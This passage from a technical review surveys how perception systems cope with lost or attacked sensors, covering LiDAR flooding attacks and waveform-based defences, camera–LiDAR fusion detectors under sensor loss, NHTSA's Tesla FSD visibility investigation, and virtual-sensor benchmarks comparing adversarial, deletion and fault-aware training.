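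Later road tests weakened that conclusion. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues used a more intense form of flooding, in which some false pulses match the code by chance. In stationary tests, this flooding removed 96% of the points in the target area on the XT32 and all of them on another coded sensor, the AT128.

They also attacked a car moving at up to 60 km/h, from as far as 110 metres away. Against the Horizon, which has random timing, at least 96% of attempts to hide a pedestrian succeeded until the car was 20 metres away. That is roughly the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding the driver's reaction time. In about two years, the speed of the cars attacked had risen from walking pace to ordinary road speeds.

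The results for coded pulses on the moving car are harder to interpret because the detector often missed the pedestrian even without the attack. This table compares its misses with and without the attack on the AT128 at 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian | Missed without attack | Missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50–70 m | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 51% | 50% |

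The attack clearly worked at long range but made no measurable difference at 20 to 30 metres. Coding may still offer some protection at the distances where the car has to brake, but it is impossible to tell with a detector that misses half of all pedestrians.

The car also still relied on LiDAR, at least in open-source software. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues had Autoware drive a small vehicle towards an inflatable car at 5 km/h. The vehicle normally stopped seven metres short, but under attack it hit the inflatable car. It used an older LiDAR, the VLP-32c, and commercial robotaxis may have protections that nobody outside their companies has tested.

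Flooding is easier to notice than the original attack in one respect, because real scenes rarely produce such random scatter. The gap check would probably miss it, since the scattered points can fill the empty angles. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues suggest measuring how random the points are and slowing the car when the randomness is too high. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that looks for the attack's frequency pattern in the raw timing data.

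### Getting the lost echoes back

An alarm warns the car that part of the scan is unreliable, but it does not restore the missing obstacle. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) found in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* that much of the missing information is still inside the sensor. A LiDAR records how the strength of the returning light changes over time, then keeps only a peak. Under flooding, the real echo is usually still in that recording as a weaker peak. Two scenes with identical point clouds can therefore have different raw signals.

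To find the real echo, the defence uses the fact that many LiDARs measure several directions at once. The attacker's light reaches all the receivers in the same pattern, while real echoes differ because each beam hits something at a different distance. A neural network learns to mark the attacker's pulses so that the system can remove them and pick the signal's peak again. In simulated attacks on a sensor that measured at least four directions at once, the network restored 82 to 90% of points to within half a metre of their true position. Without it, about 3% were that close. Subtracting the average signal instead restored less than half of the points, because it also weakened the real echoes.

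The network had trained only on simulated attacks, but it worked on a real sensor modified to output the full signal. The network allowed a detector to find 92% of the hidden vehicles in stationary tests and 73% in driving tests at up to 30.5 km/h. Without an attack-free recording of the same drives, it isn't clear how many of the remaining 27% the detector would have missed anyway.

*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype chip meant to reject false echoes before they become points. The chip is designed to code each pulse pair by varying both the spacing and the relative strength of the two pulses. A false pair might match the spacing by chance, but it is much less likely to match the strength as well. With a pedestrian 40 metres away, 73% of measurements remained correct under flooding,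 compared with none without the code.

That result is preliminary. Nonaka and colleagues ran the test indoors and applied the strength check afterwards to two separate scans, so the chip has not yet done this in real time. They tested only the earlier form of flooding, and they note that stopping an attacker who relays the sensor's own pulses would require another defence. A better code also might not protect the sensor's electronics, which *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) disrupts with electromagnetic interference instead of light.

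### Switching off a drone's sensor

An attacker can also cause deletion by changing a sensor's settings. In *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation*, Erba, Castellanos and colleagues (2024) studied drones whose motion sensor an attacker had suspended or slowed down. Depending on the hardware, the flight controller then received no data, a default value or an old reading. In their experiments, drones crashed or strayed more than 30 metres off course without triggering the anomaly detectors tested. Those detectors look for implausible readings or unusual activity in the controller, but these readings came from the drone's own sensor through its normal connection. Checking that the sensor is still updating and that its settings have not changed would address the loss more directly.

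## Driving systems that lose a camera or LiDAR

A car can lose a whole sensor without a laser attack if a connector breaks, a camera stops sending images, or mud covers a lens. In cars with both cameras and LiDAR, another sensor usually still covers the same stretch of road, but whether it helps depends on how the software combines the sensors' data.

### How cameras and LiDAR share one map

Most tests of camera or LiDAR loss use nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. Each recording car had a 32-beam LiDAR and six cameras that together covered every direction. A detector has to find ten kinds of object, such as cars and pedestrians, and locate each object in 3D.

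Many detectors first build a bird's-eye-view map, a grid laid over the ground around the car. Each cell holds a list of numbers, called features, that describe what is there. LiDAR points already have 3D positions, so a network can sort them directly into cells. A camera image doesn't contain distances, so a second network estimates how far away each part of the image is and puts that part's features in the matching cell.

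Most detectors then merge the two maps by concatenation, which means joining the camera's list and the LiDAR's list in every cell (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2023, *UniBEV*). A final network takes the joined lists and outputs the objects. It expects lists of a fixed length, so if the LiDAR fails, the system has to fill the LiDAR's half of each list, usually with zeros. This is zero fill again, but inside the network instead of in the raw data.

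### Why working cameras may not help

Suppose the final network scores a cell as 0.5 × camera + 2 × LiDAR and reports a car if the score is above 5. If both features are 4, the score is 10. Without the camera it is 8, and the network still finds the car. Without LiDAR it is 2, and the network misses the car. A camera weight of 2 would have let the network find the car from the camera alone, but training didn't raise the weight that far because LiDAR was always present and already gave the right answer.

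Losing a sensor can make a real detector fail completely. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, tested BEVFusion, a widely used detector that merges its camera and LiDAR maps by concatenation. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. BEVFusion scored 66.9 with both sensors and 0.0 without LiDAR. A detector trained only on camera images scored 32.6, so BEVFusion failed to use much of the information still available in the images.

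Some designs also use LiDAR distances to place the camera's features on the map, so losing LiDAR damages the camera's contribution too. Zhang and colleagues built a network with two routes from the images to the map, one that relies on LiDAR and one that doesn't. With the LiDAR missing, the network scored an mAP of 0.0 when forced to use the first route and 31.6 when forced to use the second. TransFusion, another detector, has a different weakness because it uses only the point cloud to choose where to look for objects, as Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues explain in *MultiCorrupt* (2024).

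Partial loss causes the same problem. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the LiDAR points in a 120° sector, BEVFusion's mAP fell to 20.2, slightly less than a third of its full score. If objects were spread evenly around the car, LiDAR alone would achieve about a third, so the cameras seem to have contributed almost nothing in the other 240°.

### Removing cameras and single frames

*RoboBEV* (2023) introduced two tests of missing images. Camera Crash removes the same cameras continuously, while Frame Lost randomly drops images from each camera at every moment. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) applied an expanded version of the benchmark to 33 models, 30 of which use only cameras. Camera Crash removed two, four or five of the six cameras, and Frame Lost dropped each image with a probability of 2/6, 4/6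 or 5/6. Averaged over the three levels, each test therefore removed 61% of the images.

Xie and colleagues report that 22 camera-only detectors kept 53 to 71% of their normal scores under Camera Crash and 48 to 65% under Frame Lost. Every detector did worse under Frame Lost, possibly because it drops images independently, so all six can be missing at once. At the highest setting, this happens about a third of the time, whereas Camera Crash always leaves at least one camera.

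A detector could use its memory of earlier images to fill these gaps. Xie and colleagues conclude that a long memory generally improves robustness, but their results for lost frames are less clear. Under Frame Lost, the long-memory version of a detector called SOLOFusion still scored higher than the short-memory version, but it kept 51% of its score while the short-memory version kept 56%.

Losing camera images also hurt a model that marks vehicles on a top-down map. Its overlap with the correct areas fell from 0.35 when all cameras worked to 0.20 under Camera Crash and 0.17 under Frame Lost. *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (2025) extends such tests to networks that draw road maps from cameras and LiDAR, using 13 combinations of faults.

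### Which sensor costs most to lose

Xie and colleagues also tested detectors that use both cameras and LiDAR, removing one input at a time. With every camera image black, BEVFusion's mAP fell from 68.5 to 62.5 and TransFusion's from 64.5 to 57.6. Removing all the LiDAR points reduced the scores to zero, so the team kept the points in a 90° sector in front of the car. With those points, BEVFusion's mAP was 7.9 and TransFusion's was 3.4.

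A detector that misses most of the road users around it can still keep a respectable nuScenes detection score (NDS), which these benchmarks use alongside mAP. The percentages for Camera Crash and Frame Lost are also based on NDS. Half of the score comes from mAP and half from how accurately the detector estimates the position, size, direction, speed and state of the objects it does find. With the narrowed LiDAR, BEVFusion lost 88% of its mAP but only 53% of its NDS, and nearly nine-tenths of the remaining NDS came from the accuracy of those estimates.

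*MultiCorrupt* tests five detectors that combine cameras and LiDAR. When camera images went missing at random, with probabilities from 20 to 60%, the detectors kept 84 to 98.5% of their nuScenes detection score (NDS). When the LiDAR had 16, 8 or 4 of its 32 beams left, they kept only 63 to 79%. TransFusion did best of the five with missing images and worst with missing beams. It probably tolerates camera faults well because it depends so little on the cameras.

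Beemelmanns and colleagues also removed 70, 80 or 90% of the LiDAR points at random, and the detectors kept 85 to 93% of their NDS. Removing beams lowered the score more, even though it deleted less of the data on average. As with missing patches in images, a missing strip of the scene is harder to make up for than scattered missing points.

Later benchmarks combine faults. *MSC-Bench* (2025) has 16 fault types, some of which remove cameras while the LiDAR also loses echoes or picks up interference. This matters because a detector that handles camera loss by relying on LiDAR may have no reliable input when both are damaged. Comparing scores between benchmarks is risky because, as *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) points out, they differ in how they create faults, how severe the faults are and how they score the results.

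Zhang and colleagues avoid some of this problem by testing many detectors in the same setting. The table gives the mAP of several. The training data for the last five included examples with whole sensors removed, and the last is Zhang and colleagues' own modification of BEVFusion.

| Detector | Both sensors | No LiDAR | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| TransFusion | 66.8 | 0.1 | 61.1 |
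| SparseFusion | 70.9 | 0.0 | 57.8 |
| BEVFusion, trained with sensors removed | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| UniBEV | 63.2 | 33.5 | 57.1 |
| CMT | 69.7 | 37.8 | 61.0 |
| MoME | 70.3 | 40.6 | 61.4 |
| Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |

Every detector in the table performs worse without LiDAR than without all six cameras, even those designed to handle the loss of LiDAR. Training cannot fully close this gap, because cameras measure distance only indirectly.

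### Training with whole sensors removed

Deletion training can remove an entire sensor from some examples. Zhang and colleagues kept both sensors in half of the examples, removed LiDAR from a quarter, and removed the cameras from the remaining quarter. For plain BEVFusion, this raised mAP without LiDAR from 0.0 to 12.1 but lowered mAP with both sensors from 66.9 to 56.1.

That is a large drop, but it may not be typical. Retraining also lowered BEVFusion's score without cameras, from 56.2 to 44.1, even though the training had included examples without camera input. This suggests that the training went badly. CMT was also trained on examples with missing sensors, and it scored 69.7 with both sensors. The training schedule can also matter a lot. Zhang and colleagues' own network scored 68.3 with both sensors when they trained the camera route first, but only 41.6 when they trained everything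 together from the start.

To cope with losing a sensor, a network has to train on examples that lack that sensor. When Zhang and colleagues trained their network with cameras sometimes missing but LiDAR always present, its mAP without LiDAR was 5.2. Removing LiDAR from 10% of the examples raised this to 22.1, and removing it from 25% raised it to 32.8. A network that had never trained without cameras scored 34.8 when the cameras failed, compared with 63.6 for the balanced version.

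### Merging maps without filling the gap

Another remedy changes the merging rule so that a missing sensor needs no fill value. Suppose a cell's camera feature is 6 and its LiDAR feature is 8, so their average is 7. If the LiDAR fails and the system fills the gap with zero, the average drops to 3. If the system instead averages only the features it has, the result is 6, close to what the final network normally receives.

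Wang and colleagues' detector, UniBEV, uses a weighted version of this rule. For each feature, the merged value is

a × camera + (1 − a) × LiDAR,

where training sets a separate weight a for each feature. If only one sensor works, its weight becomes 1. UniBEV also builds both maps with the same type of network, to make their features more alike.

UniBEV and a version of BEVFusion were both trained on examples with missing sensors. UniBEV scored 64.2 with both sensors, 58.2 with LiDAR alone and 35.0 with cameras alone, compared with 58.7, 49.1 and 22.6 for BEVFusion. The two detectors differ in more than the merging rule, so the whole difference can't be attributed to that rule. A more informative comparison is with UniBEV's own branches trained separately, which scored 57.8 for LiDAR and 36.9 for cameras. After losing a sensor, UniBEV did about as well as a detector designed for the remaining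 one.

In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) made a smaller change to BEVFusion. Their system averages the two maps when both are present and otherwise passes on the remaining map unchanged. They retrained only the part of the network after the merge, using all three combinations of sensors.

| Sensors | BEVFusion | SB-BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 66.9 | 67.4 |
| LiDAR only | 56.4 | 64.5 |
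| Cameras only | 1.1 | 20.0 |

With both sensors working, the change barely affected performance. mAP rose slightly and NDS fell from 70.3 to 69.7. With LiDAR alone, the detector lost less than three points. The camera-only score is still well below UniBEV's, perhaps because Essl and colleagues did not retrain the network that turns images into a map.

A system can also try to predict the missing features. *Repair Before You Fuse* describes ModalPatch, which predicts them from earlier moments without retraining the detector. This resembles filling a gap with the last reading, and the prediction presumably becomes less useful the longer the sensor is out.

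### Separate branches for each sensor

Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute SparseFusion's robustness to many faults to its separate branches, which detect objects from each sensor almost independently. But SparseFusion scored 0.0 when Zhang and colleagues tested it without LiDAR. Separate branches don't help much if the step that combines their results still depends on both.

MoME, presented in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), has three decoders, one for camera features, one for LiDAR features and one for both. The researchers first ran all three and kept the answers with the highest confidence. Even with every sensor working, mAP was only 33.4, because the decoders' confidence scores were not comparable and a poor answer could score highest.

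They then added a router, a small network that sends each candidate object to a single decoder. It uses only the features around that candidate, so its choice can vary across the scene. They trained it by removing the LiDAR from a third of the examples and the cameras from another third. With both sensors working, the router sent 94% of candidates to the joint decoder. Without LiDAR it sent 92% to the camera decoder, and without cameras it sent all of them to the LiDAR decoder. When the LiDAR covered only 120°, it sent 62% to the camera decoder, although its training included no partial losses.

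In Park and colleagues' own tests, MoME scored 71.2 with both sensors, compared with 70.3 for CMT, the detector it is based on. MoME led by 4.2 points without LiDAR and by 6.7 with the narrowed LiDAR. It took 274 milliseconds to process its inputs, compared with 270 for CMT.

Zhang and colleagues' Grace-BEV also uses a router, which controls how much the map relies on the camera route that needs LiDAR. When LiDAR was missing, that route's average weight fell from 0.81 to about 0.49. Adding the router and a new merging step to BEVFusion raised mAP by 1.4 points with both sensors present and increased processing time by about 0.1%. Protecting against sensor loss therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy when both sensors work, although it does require more elaborate training. None of these experiments tested whether adversarial training against small perturbations would help.

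### When the camera still sends an image

A system that averages only the sensors that are present must detect which ones are present. A camera covered in mud or facing the sun still sends complete images, so a check for missing data would not detect the problem. Routers have an advantage because they route candidates based on the features themselves, but Park and colleagues' router still sent 81% of candidates to the joint decoder when simulated mud covered parts of the images.

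Such damage is far more serious for a car without LiDAR. In the same mud test, BEVFusion's mAP fell from 68.5 to 64.8, while DETR3D, a camera-only detector, fell from 34.9 to 14.3.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating this kind of problem in Tesla cars. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a human-supervised driver-assistance system, uses only cameras to sense the road. Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021 and developed software to detect when the cameras' view deteriorates. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records the outcome of a preliminary investigation that began in October 2024 with four reported crashes and later covered nine, one of them fatal.

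In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. These conditions include glare and airborne material such as fog or dust. Tesla's records include further crashes in similar conditions where the warning was late or missing. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

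On March 18, 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. It also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related. Tesla had started work on an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA is concerned that the updated version may also fail to detect poor visibility or warn drivers properly. When it opened the engineering analysis, it did not know which cars had received the update.

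These findings concern particular crashes and are not a ruling that the cars are defective. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, still refers to an "alleged defect", defined as FSD's failure to detect its degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA suggests in the letter that drivers may not have known that FSD had reached its limits. Tesla has said publicly that a newer way of processing camera data eliminates the effect of glare, and NHTSA asks for the tests behind that claim.

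The Tesla documents describe cameras that could not see well, but none identifies a camera that had stopped working. They are therefore evidence about undetected loss of information, similar to the mud test, rather than about the complete sensor failures in most benchmarks.

### What crash records leave out

We can't tell from nine crashes how often FSD's cameras lose their view. The investigation drew its cases from mandatory crash reports and the media, so it would not include a camera that was dazzled for two seconds on an empty road. The crash count may also be too low, because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes. NHTSA has asked for the distance driven with FSD each month, which could be used to calculate crashes per mile. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of times the view deteriorated,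 including the times when it did so without incident.

It is also hard to tell which part of the system caused a crash when the driving model missed a vehicle and the fault detector warned too late. A better model might have found the vehicle in the same poor images. If the images no longer showed the vehicle, only another sensor or an earlier warning could have helped, and the warning would have helped only if the driver reacted in time.

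In its letter, NHTSA requests data that could help separate these explanations: video and vehicle logs from each crash, the time between the start of poor visibility and the first alert, and the number of times the detection software was right or wrong in testing. Investigators could use the recordings to check whether the vehicle ahead was still visible when FSD missed it. NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the sound. That change could matter even if the software detected every loss of visibility, because the driver still has to notice the warning.

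## Failed channels in virtual sensors

The driving experiments did not settle whether adversarial training also protects a system that loses a sensor. Research on virtual sensors tests this directly. A virtual sensor is a model that estimates something hard to measure from readings that are easier to get. For example, no instrument can directly measure the charge left in a battery, so software infers it from the current, voltage and temperature.

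*MuViS* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) collects virtual-sensor tasks from six fields. In one task, the model estimates the temperature of a car's front left tyre from 11 channels that describe the car's motion and controls. It receives the last 50 seconds of each channel, at one reading per second. An infrared sensor aimed at the tread supplied the correct temperatures for training, and a good enough model would let engineers leave that sensor out. But any of the 11 input channels can fail.

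### Ten faults, one channel at a time

*Reliable Virtual Sensing*, by Brandt and colleagues, extends the collection into MuViS-C, a benchmark of sensor failures. Of its nine datasets, two cover air pollution in Beijing, three cover the sideways speed of racing cars, and the other four cover heart rate, battery charge, a simulated chemical plant and tyre temperature. The datasets have between 6 and 33 input channels. The benchmark compares two types of model built from decision trees and four types of neural network, including a transformer called TST.

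Preprocessing rescales every channel to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The benchmark then alters one channel at a time in one of ten ways. A fault can add a constant offset, noise, occasional spikes or one of two kinds of drift. It can also multiply the readings by a fixed or growing factor, or limit extreme values sharply or gently. The tenth fault is the stuck-at fault, or hard fault, in which the channel outputs a constant value.

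Each fault has 20 severity levels. For the hard fault, the constant value rises from 0.15 to 3 standard deviations above the channel's mean. A separate test sets the value to the mean, which imitates a system that has detected the failure and filled the gap. Both tests delete the same information and differ only in the fill value.

The main measure of harm is *relative performance under corruption*, or rPC:

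rPC = average error with one faulty channel / error with all channels working.

The error is the root mean square error, which gives large mistakes extra weight. An rPC of 1 means the fault left the error unchanged, and 2 means it doubled it. The average covers every channel in turn, so it describes the deletion of a random channel rather than a chosen one. Brandt and colleagues combine the nine datasets with a geometric mean (the ninth root of the product of the nine ratios), which keeps one extreme result from dominating.

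A model that ignored its inputs and always gave the average answer would score a perfect rPC of 1, so a low rPC doesn't by itself make a model useful. The benchmark therefore also reports absolute error, divided by the best model's error on each dataset to cancel the units.

### Three ways to train the same network

Brandt and colleagues tried three defences, all on TST. The first was adversarial training, in which a PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget altered a quarter or half of each training batch.

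Deletion training in MuViS-C uses a version of Input Sensor Dropout (ISensD), which comes from work on satellite data by Mena, Arenas and Dengel (2024), *Increasing the Robustness of Model Predictions to Missing Sensors in Earth Observation*. For each training example, this version keeps a random set of channels and sets the others to zero. Every set with at least one channel is equally likely, so a typical example lacks about half of its channels. With 11 channels, only one of the 2,047 possible sets is complete.

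The last defence was F2F, which Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2025) introduced in *From Faults to Features*. First, part of the network learns to reconstruct the true readings from damaged inputs. The training program damages stretches of some channels by replacing them with the mean, adding an offset or adding noise. The researchers then freeze this part of the network and train only a small final part to produce the estimate. Because mean replacement removes the original readings, F2F includes some deletion training.

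### Filling the gap with the mean

The table shows the results when the system replaced one channel with its mean. Lower values are better in every column. The two absolute columns use different reference models, so their values can't be compared.

| Training | Absolute error, all channels working | rPC, one channel at its mean | Absolute error, one channel at its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.329 | 1.718 | 1.403 |
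| PGD | 1.764 | 1.275 | 1.381 |
| F2F | 1.601 | 1.208 | 1.188 |
| ISensD | 1.687 | 1.034 | 1.072 |

Losing a channel raised the undefended network's error by 72% and the deletion-trained network's by 3%. ISensD had the lowest rPC of any model on every dataset. Adversarial training removed more than half of the relative damage. Training on shifted points removed a much smaller share in the object-scan tests, but those tests were too mild to leave much room for improvement.

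PGD barely reduced the absolute error after a channel failed, because it made the network less accurate on working sensors. Compared with no defence, PGD raised the error on working sensors by 33% and lowered rPC by 26%, so the absolute error after a failure was only about 2% lower (1.33 × 0.74). ISensD raised the error on working sensors by 27% but lowered rPC by 40%, so the absolute error after a failure was 24% lower.

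Even PGD's 2% reduction in average absolute error depends on one task, tyre temperature. There, losing a channel raised the undefended network's error from 3.8 to 9.0 degrees on average, while the adversarially trained network's rose from 3.5 to 5.4. Fine-particle pollution was the only other task on which PGD clearly lowered the absolute error. PGD raised the error on six tasks and made almost no difference on the chemical plant. Without the tyre task, its average absolute error would be about 5% higher than with no defence. The tyre task is also the smallest, with 1,384 training examples and 280 test examples.

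Deletion training (ISensD) outperformed adversarial training (PGD) by a statistically significant margin on absolute error but not on rPC, even though ISensD ranked first in rPC on all nine datasets. The test compares average ranks, and with nine models and nine datasets, two models' average ranks must differ by about four for the difference to be significant. On rPC, ISensD's average rank was 1.0 and PGD's was 3.6, a difference of only 2.6.

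### Why deletion training costs accuracy

Mena and colleagues found that ISensD makes a model less accurate when every sensor works. In their task on fine-particle pollution, an ordinary model explained 92% of the variation, while the two versions of ISensD explained 53% and 50%. They suspect that the model learns mainly to handle incomplete inputs because it rarely trains on complete ones.

The results from MuViS-C don't fit this explanation well. The chemical plant has 33 channels, so only about one in 8.6 billion training examples would be complete, yet the error on working sensors was the same as without a defence. The heart-rate task has six channels and about one in 63 training examples is complete, but the error rose by 75%. How well the other channels can replace a missing one may matter more. Many readings in a chemical plant overlap, while the heart-rate model depends on the pulse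 signal from the wrist, which is absent from about half of its training examples.

Removing fewer channels during training might preserve more accuracy when all sensors are present. Mena and colleagues found that this accuracy tended to fall as they removed sensors more often. Kurosawa's training for seismic and machine-fault detectors drops each channel with a probability of only 0.2, which is much gentler than the version in MuViS-C.

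### When a channel sticks at the wrong value

ISensD no longer performs best when the failed channel reports a constant value other than the mean. The table gives the results for this hard fault, averaged over all 20 severities, and for added noise.

| Training | rPC, stuck channel | Absolute error, stuck channel | rPC, noisy channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.526 | 1.731 | 1.839 |
| PGD | 1.509 | 1.372 | 1.348 |
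| F2F | 1.456 | 1.202 | 1.534 |
| ISensD | 1.725 | 1.500 | 1.890 |

ISensD is still better than no defence when a channel is stuck, but it is now the weakest of the three defences. During training, a missing channel always appeared as a row of zeros, so the network could learn to disregard it. A row of twos also contains no information, but the network has not learned to disregard one and probably treats it as a real, unusually high reading. PGD does better on a stuck channel than with mean replacement, and its absolute error is 21% below that of the undefended network.

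In this benchmark, deletion training didn't help with noise. Its rPC was slightly higher than with no defence, and its absolute error was 30% higher. Training against small perturbations, however, gave some relative protection against deletion. Over all ten faults, ISensD's absolute error was 10% higher than with no defence, while PGD's was 3% lower and F2F's 11% lower.

Earlier results for F2F show a similar dependence on the fill value. *From Faults to Features* compares the full method with a version trained only with channels replaced by their mean. The simpler version did best when a channel was set to its mean, but it did worse than a network with no pretraining when a channel had a constant offset on a race track that was not in the training data.

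*Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) tested a robot control model that had been trained with one camera's image replaced by a black frame in 20% of the examples. This training raised the robot's success rate from 2.7% to 53.0% when the camera showing the whole scene froze on an old image, and from 0% to 30.0% when the wrist camera froze. Training with black images therefore helped with frozen ones, but the robot still failed about half the time or more.

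A wrong value can also be more dangerous than a neutral one in a moving car. In tests of F2F, a modified Lexus drove itself around a test area while a network estimated its sideslip angle, the angle between where the car points and where it is going. The researchers corrupted one wheel-speed sensor at a time. With an ordinary network, a safety driver had to take over within seconds on the first attempt, and the car crossed the virtual edge of the track on the second. An offset in the wheel speed caused large errors in the estimate, while replacing the channel with its mean had almost no effect. The car stayed stable with the F2F network, although it became unstable with that network too when the forward-speed sensor failed. There were too few drives to establish how often either network would fail.

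### How good the fault detector has to be

The best defence therefore depends on whether the system detects the failure. If it does, it can replace the channel's value with the channel's mean, which is the condition ISensD trained for. If it doesn't, the stuck value reaches the model. The next table gives the errors in both cases as multiples of the undefended network's error when all channels work. The figures are the relative errors above multiplied by each network's error on working sensors.

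| Training | All channels working | Failure detected, mean fill | Failure undetected, stuck channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.00 | 1.72 | 2.53 |
| PGD | 1.33 | 1.69 | 2.00 |
| F2F | 1.20 | 1.46 | 1.75 |
| ISensD | 1.27 | 1.31 | 2.19 |

If every failure is a stuck channel and the detector catches a fraction p of them, ISensD's average error is 1.31p + 2.19(1 − p) and F2F's is 1.46p + 1.75(1 − p). ISensD does better than F2F when p exceeds about three quarters, and better than PGD when p exceeds about a third. These thresholds are rough because they are based on averages over nine very different tasks.

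The system also loses good data when a detector raises a false alarm and rejects a working channel. This increases the error by about 3% with ISensD, compared with 72% for the undefended network. Deletion training therefore lets engineers use a more sensitive detector, which catches more real failures but also raises more false alarms.

If failures are rare, ISensD's lower accuracy on working sensors outweighs its benefit. Even with a perfect detector, a channel would have to be missing about 40% of the time before ISensD had a lower average error than no defence. But a system with a good detector could keep both networks, using the ordinary one while every channel works and switching to the deletion-trained one after a failure. Brandt and colleagues didn't test this.

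MuViS-C also doesn't test the detector itself. *Probabilistic Sensor Fault Detection in Bridge Structural Health Monitoring Systems* describes a detector for a concrete bridge in Worms, Germany. It uses the correlations between sensors to recognise unusual combinations of readings, and it found offsets, drifts and scaling errors. But damage to the bridge can also produce unusual readings. A virtual sensor in a car would face a similar problem, because the estimate matters most during a skid, which might look like a broken sensor.

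### Decision trees with no defence

Two of the models in MuViS-C, XGBoost and CatBoost, held up well without special training. Both add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which compares particular readings with thresholds.

| Model | rPC, mean fill | Absolute error, mean fill | rPC, stuck channel | Absolute error, stuck channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 1.358 | 1.209 | 1.634 | 1.221 |
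| CatBoost | 1.500 | 1.195 | 1.843 | 1.232 |

In absolute terms, the tree models, CatBoost and XGBoost, both beat the adversarially trained transformer in both tests and came close to F2F. ISensD was clearly better than the trees only when the system replaced the missing values with the mean. Over all ten faults, CatBoost had the lowest average absolute error of any model, at 1.162, followed by XGBoost at 1.202. CatBoost was also slightly more accurate than the undefended transformer on working sensors.

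Thresholds may explain why extreme stuck values affect tree models less than neural networks. If a tree splits on whether the brake reading is more than 1.5 standard deviations above its mean, readings of 1.6 and 3 follow the same branch. A neural network's output can keep changing as the reading rises, so an extreme stuck value can push the estimate much further. Brandt and colleagues credit the general design of tree models but did no experiment to isolate the cause.

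Models that were accurate with working sensors were not necessarily robust to failed ones. ModernTCN, a convolutional network, was the most accurate model when all channels worked, but its error more than doubled when one channel was fixed at its mean and more than tripled when one was stuck at another value.

### Why adversarial training helps at all

The PGD examples used in training changed each reading much less than deleting a channel can. Brandt and colleagues tried limits of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations per reading. If a reading lies two standard deviations from the mean, replacing it with the mean changes it by two standard deviations, about 7 to 40 times those limits.

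As with missing pixels, the deletion and the attack are closer in size when measured by Euclidean length. The tyre task has 550 input values, and moving each by 0.3 gives a length of about 7.0. Deleting one channel changes only 50 values, but they typically lie about one standard deviation from the mean, which gives a length of about 7.1. This similarity might explain why adversarial training carried over to some extent, though two changes of similar length may affect the network differently.

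The way Brandt and colleagues tuned PGD may also have helped it, whereas ISensD had no settings to tune. For each dataset, they tried 50 combinations of attack settings and chose one by its error on clean data and its robustness to a few faults. One of those faults was a channel stuck at its mean, the same deletion used in the final test, though they limited the overlap by using a single channel for tuning. Including faults was reasonable, because tuning on clean data alone would favour the weakest attack and leave the network almost undefended. Still, the rPC of 1.275 comes from adversarial training tuned partly on deletion, and a standard version might do worse.

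### A second comparison, in forecasting

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) tests adversarial training on a related problem. Its models predict future readings from 96 hours of past ones, and eight simulated faults damage the past readings. For each model, the paper divides the mean squared error under the most harmful fault by the error on clean data.

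PGD lowered this ratio by 0.136 on air pollution data and by 0.059 on wind turbine data, where noise and other distorted values generally did the most harm. On traffic data from 862 road sensors around San Francisco, where stuck or missing readings did the most harm, PGD raised the ratio by 0.023, while training on simulated faults lowered it by 0.025. Both traffic effects are small compared with the undefended models' ratios, which ranged from 1.18 to 1.68. They also varied so much between types of model that either average could be zero, although both kept the same direction in three separate training runs.

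This is only weak evidence that adversarial training suits distorted readings better than missing ones. The fault training in this benchmark mixed short gaps with drift, scaling and clipped values, so it wasn't purely deletion training. Windmann and colleagues also chose PGD's settings by error on clean data alone, which may have favoured weak attacks and could explain why adversarial training did little harm to accuracy here. On the traffic data, adversarial training even reduced the absolute error under faults, because it made the models more accurate overall.

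### Failures that an attacker would choose

The averages in MuViS-C reveal little about chosen deletion, but Brandt and colleagues also report one worst-case measure: the lowest severity at which a fault in a single channel can make the model no better than always predicting the training average. On tyre temperature, both the undefended and the adversarially trained transformer reached this point at 5% of the maximum severity, the mildest level tested. F2F reached it at 10% and ISensD at 20%. Across all nine datasets, the models did not differ statistically significantly on this measure.

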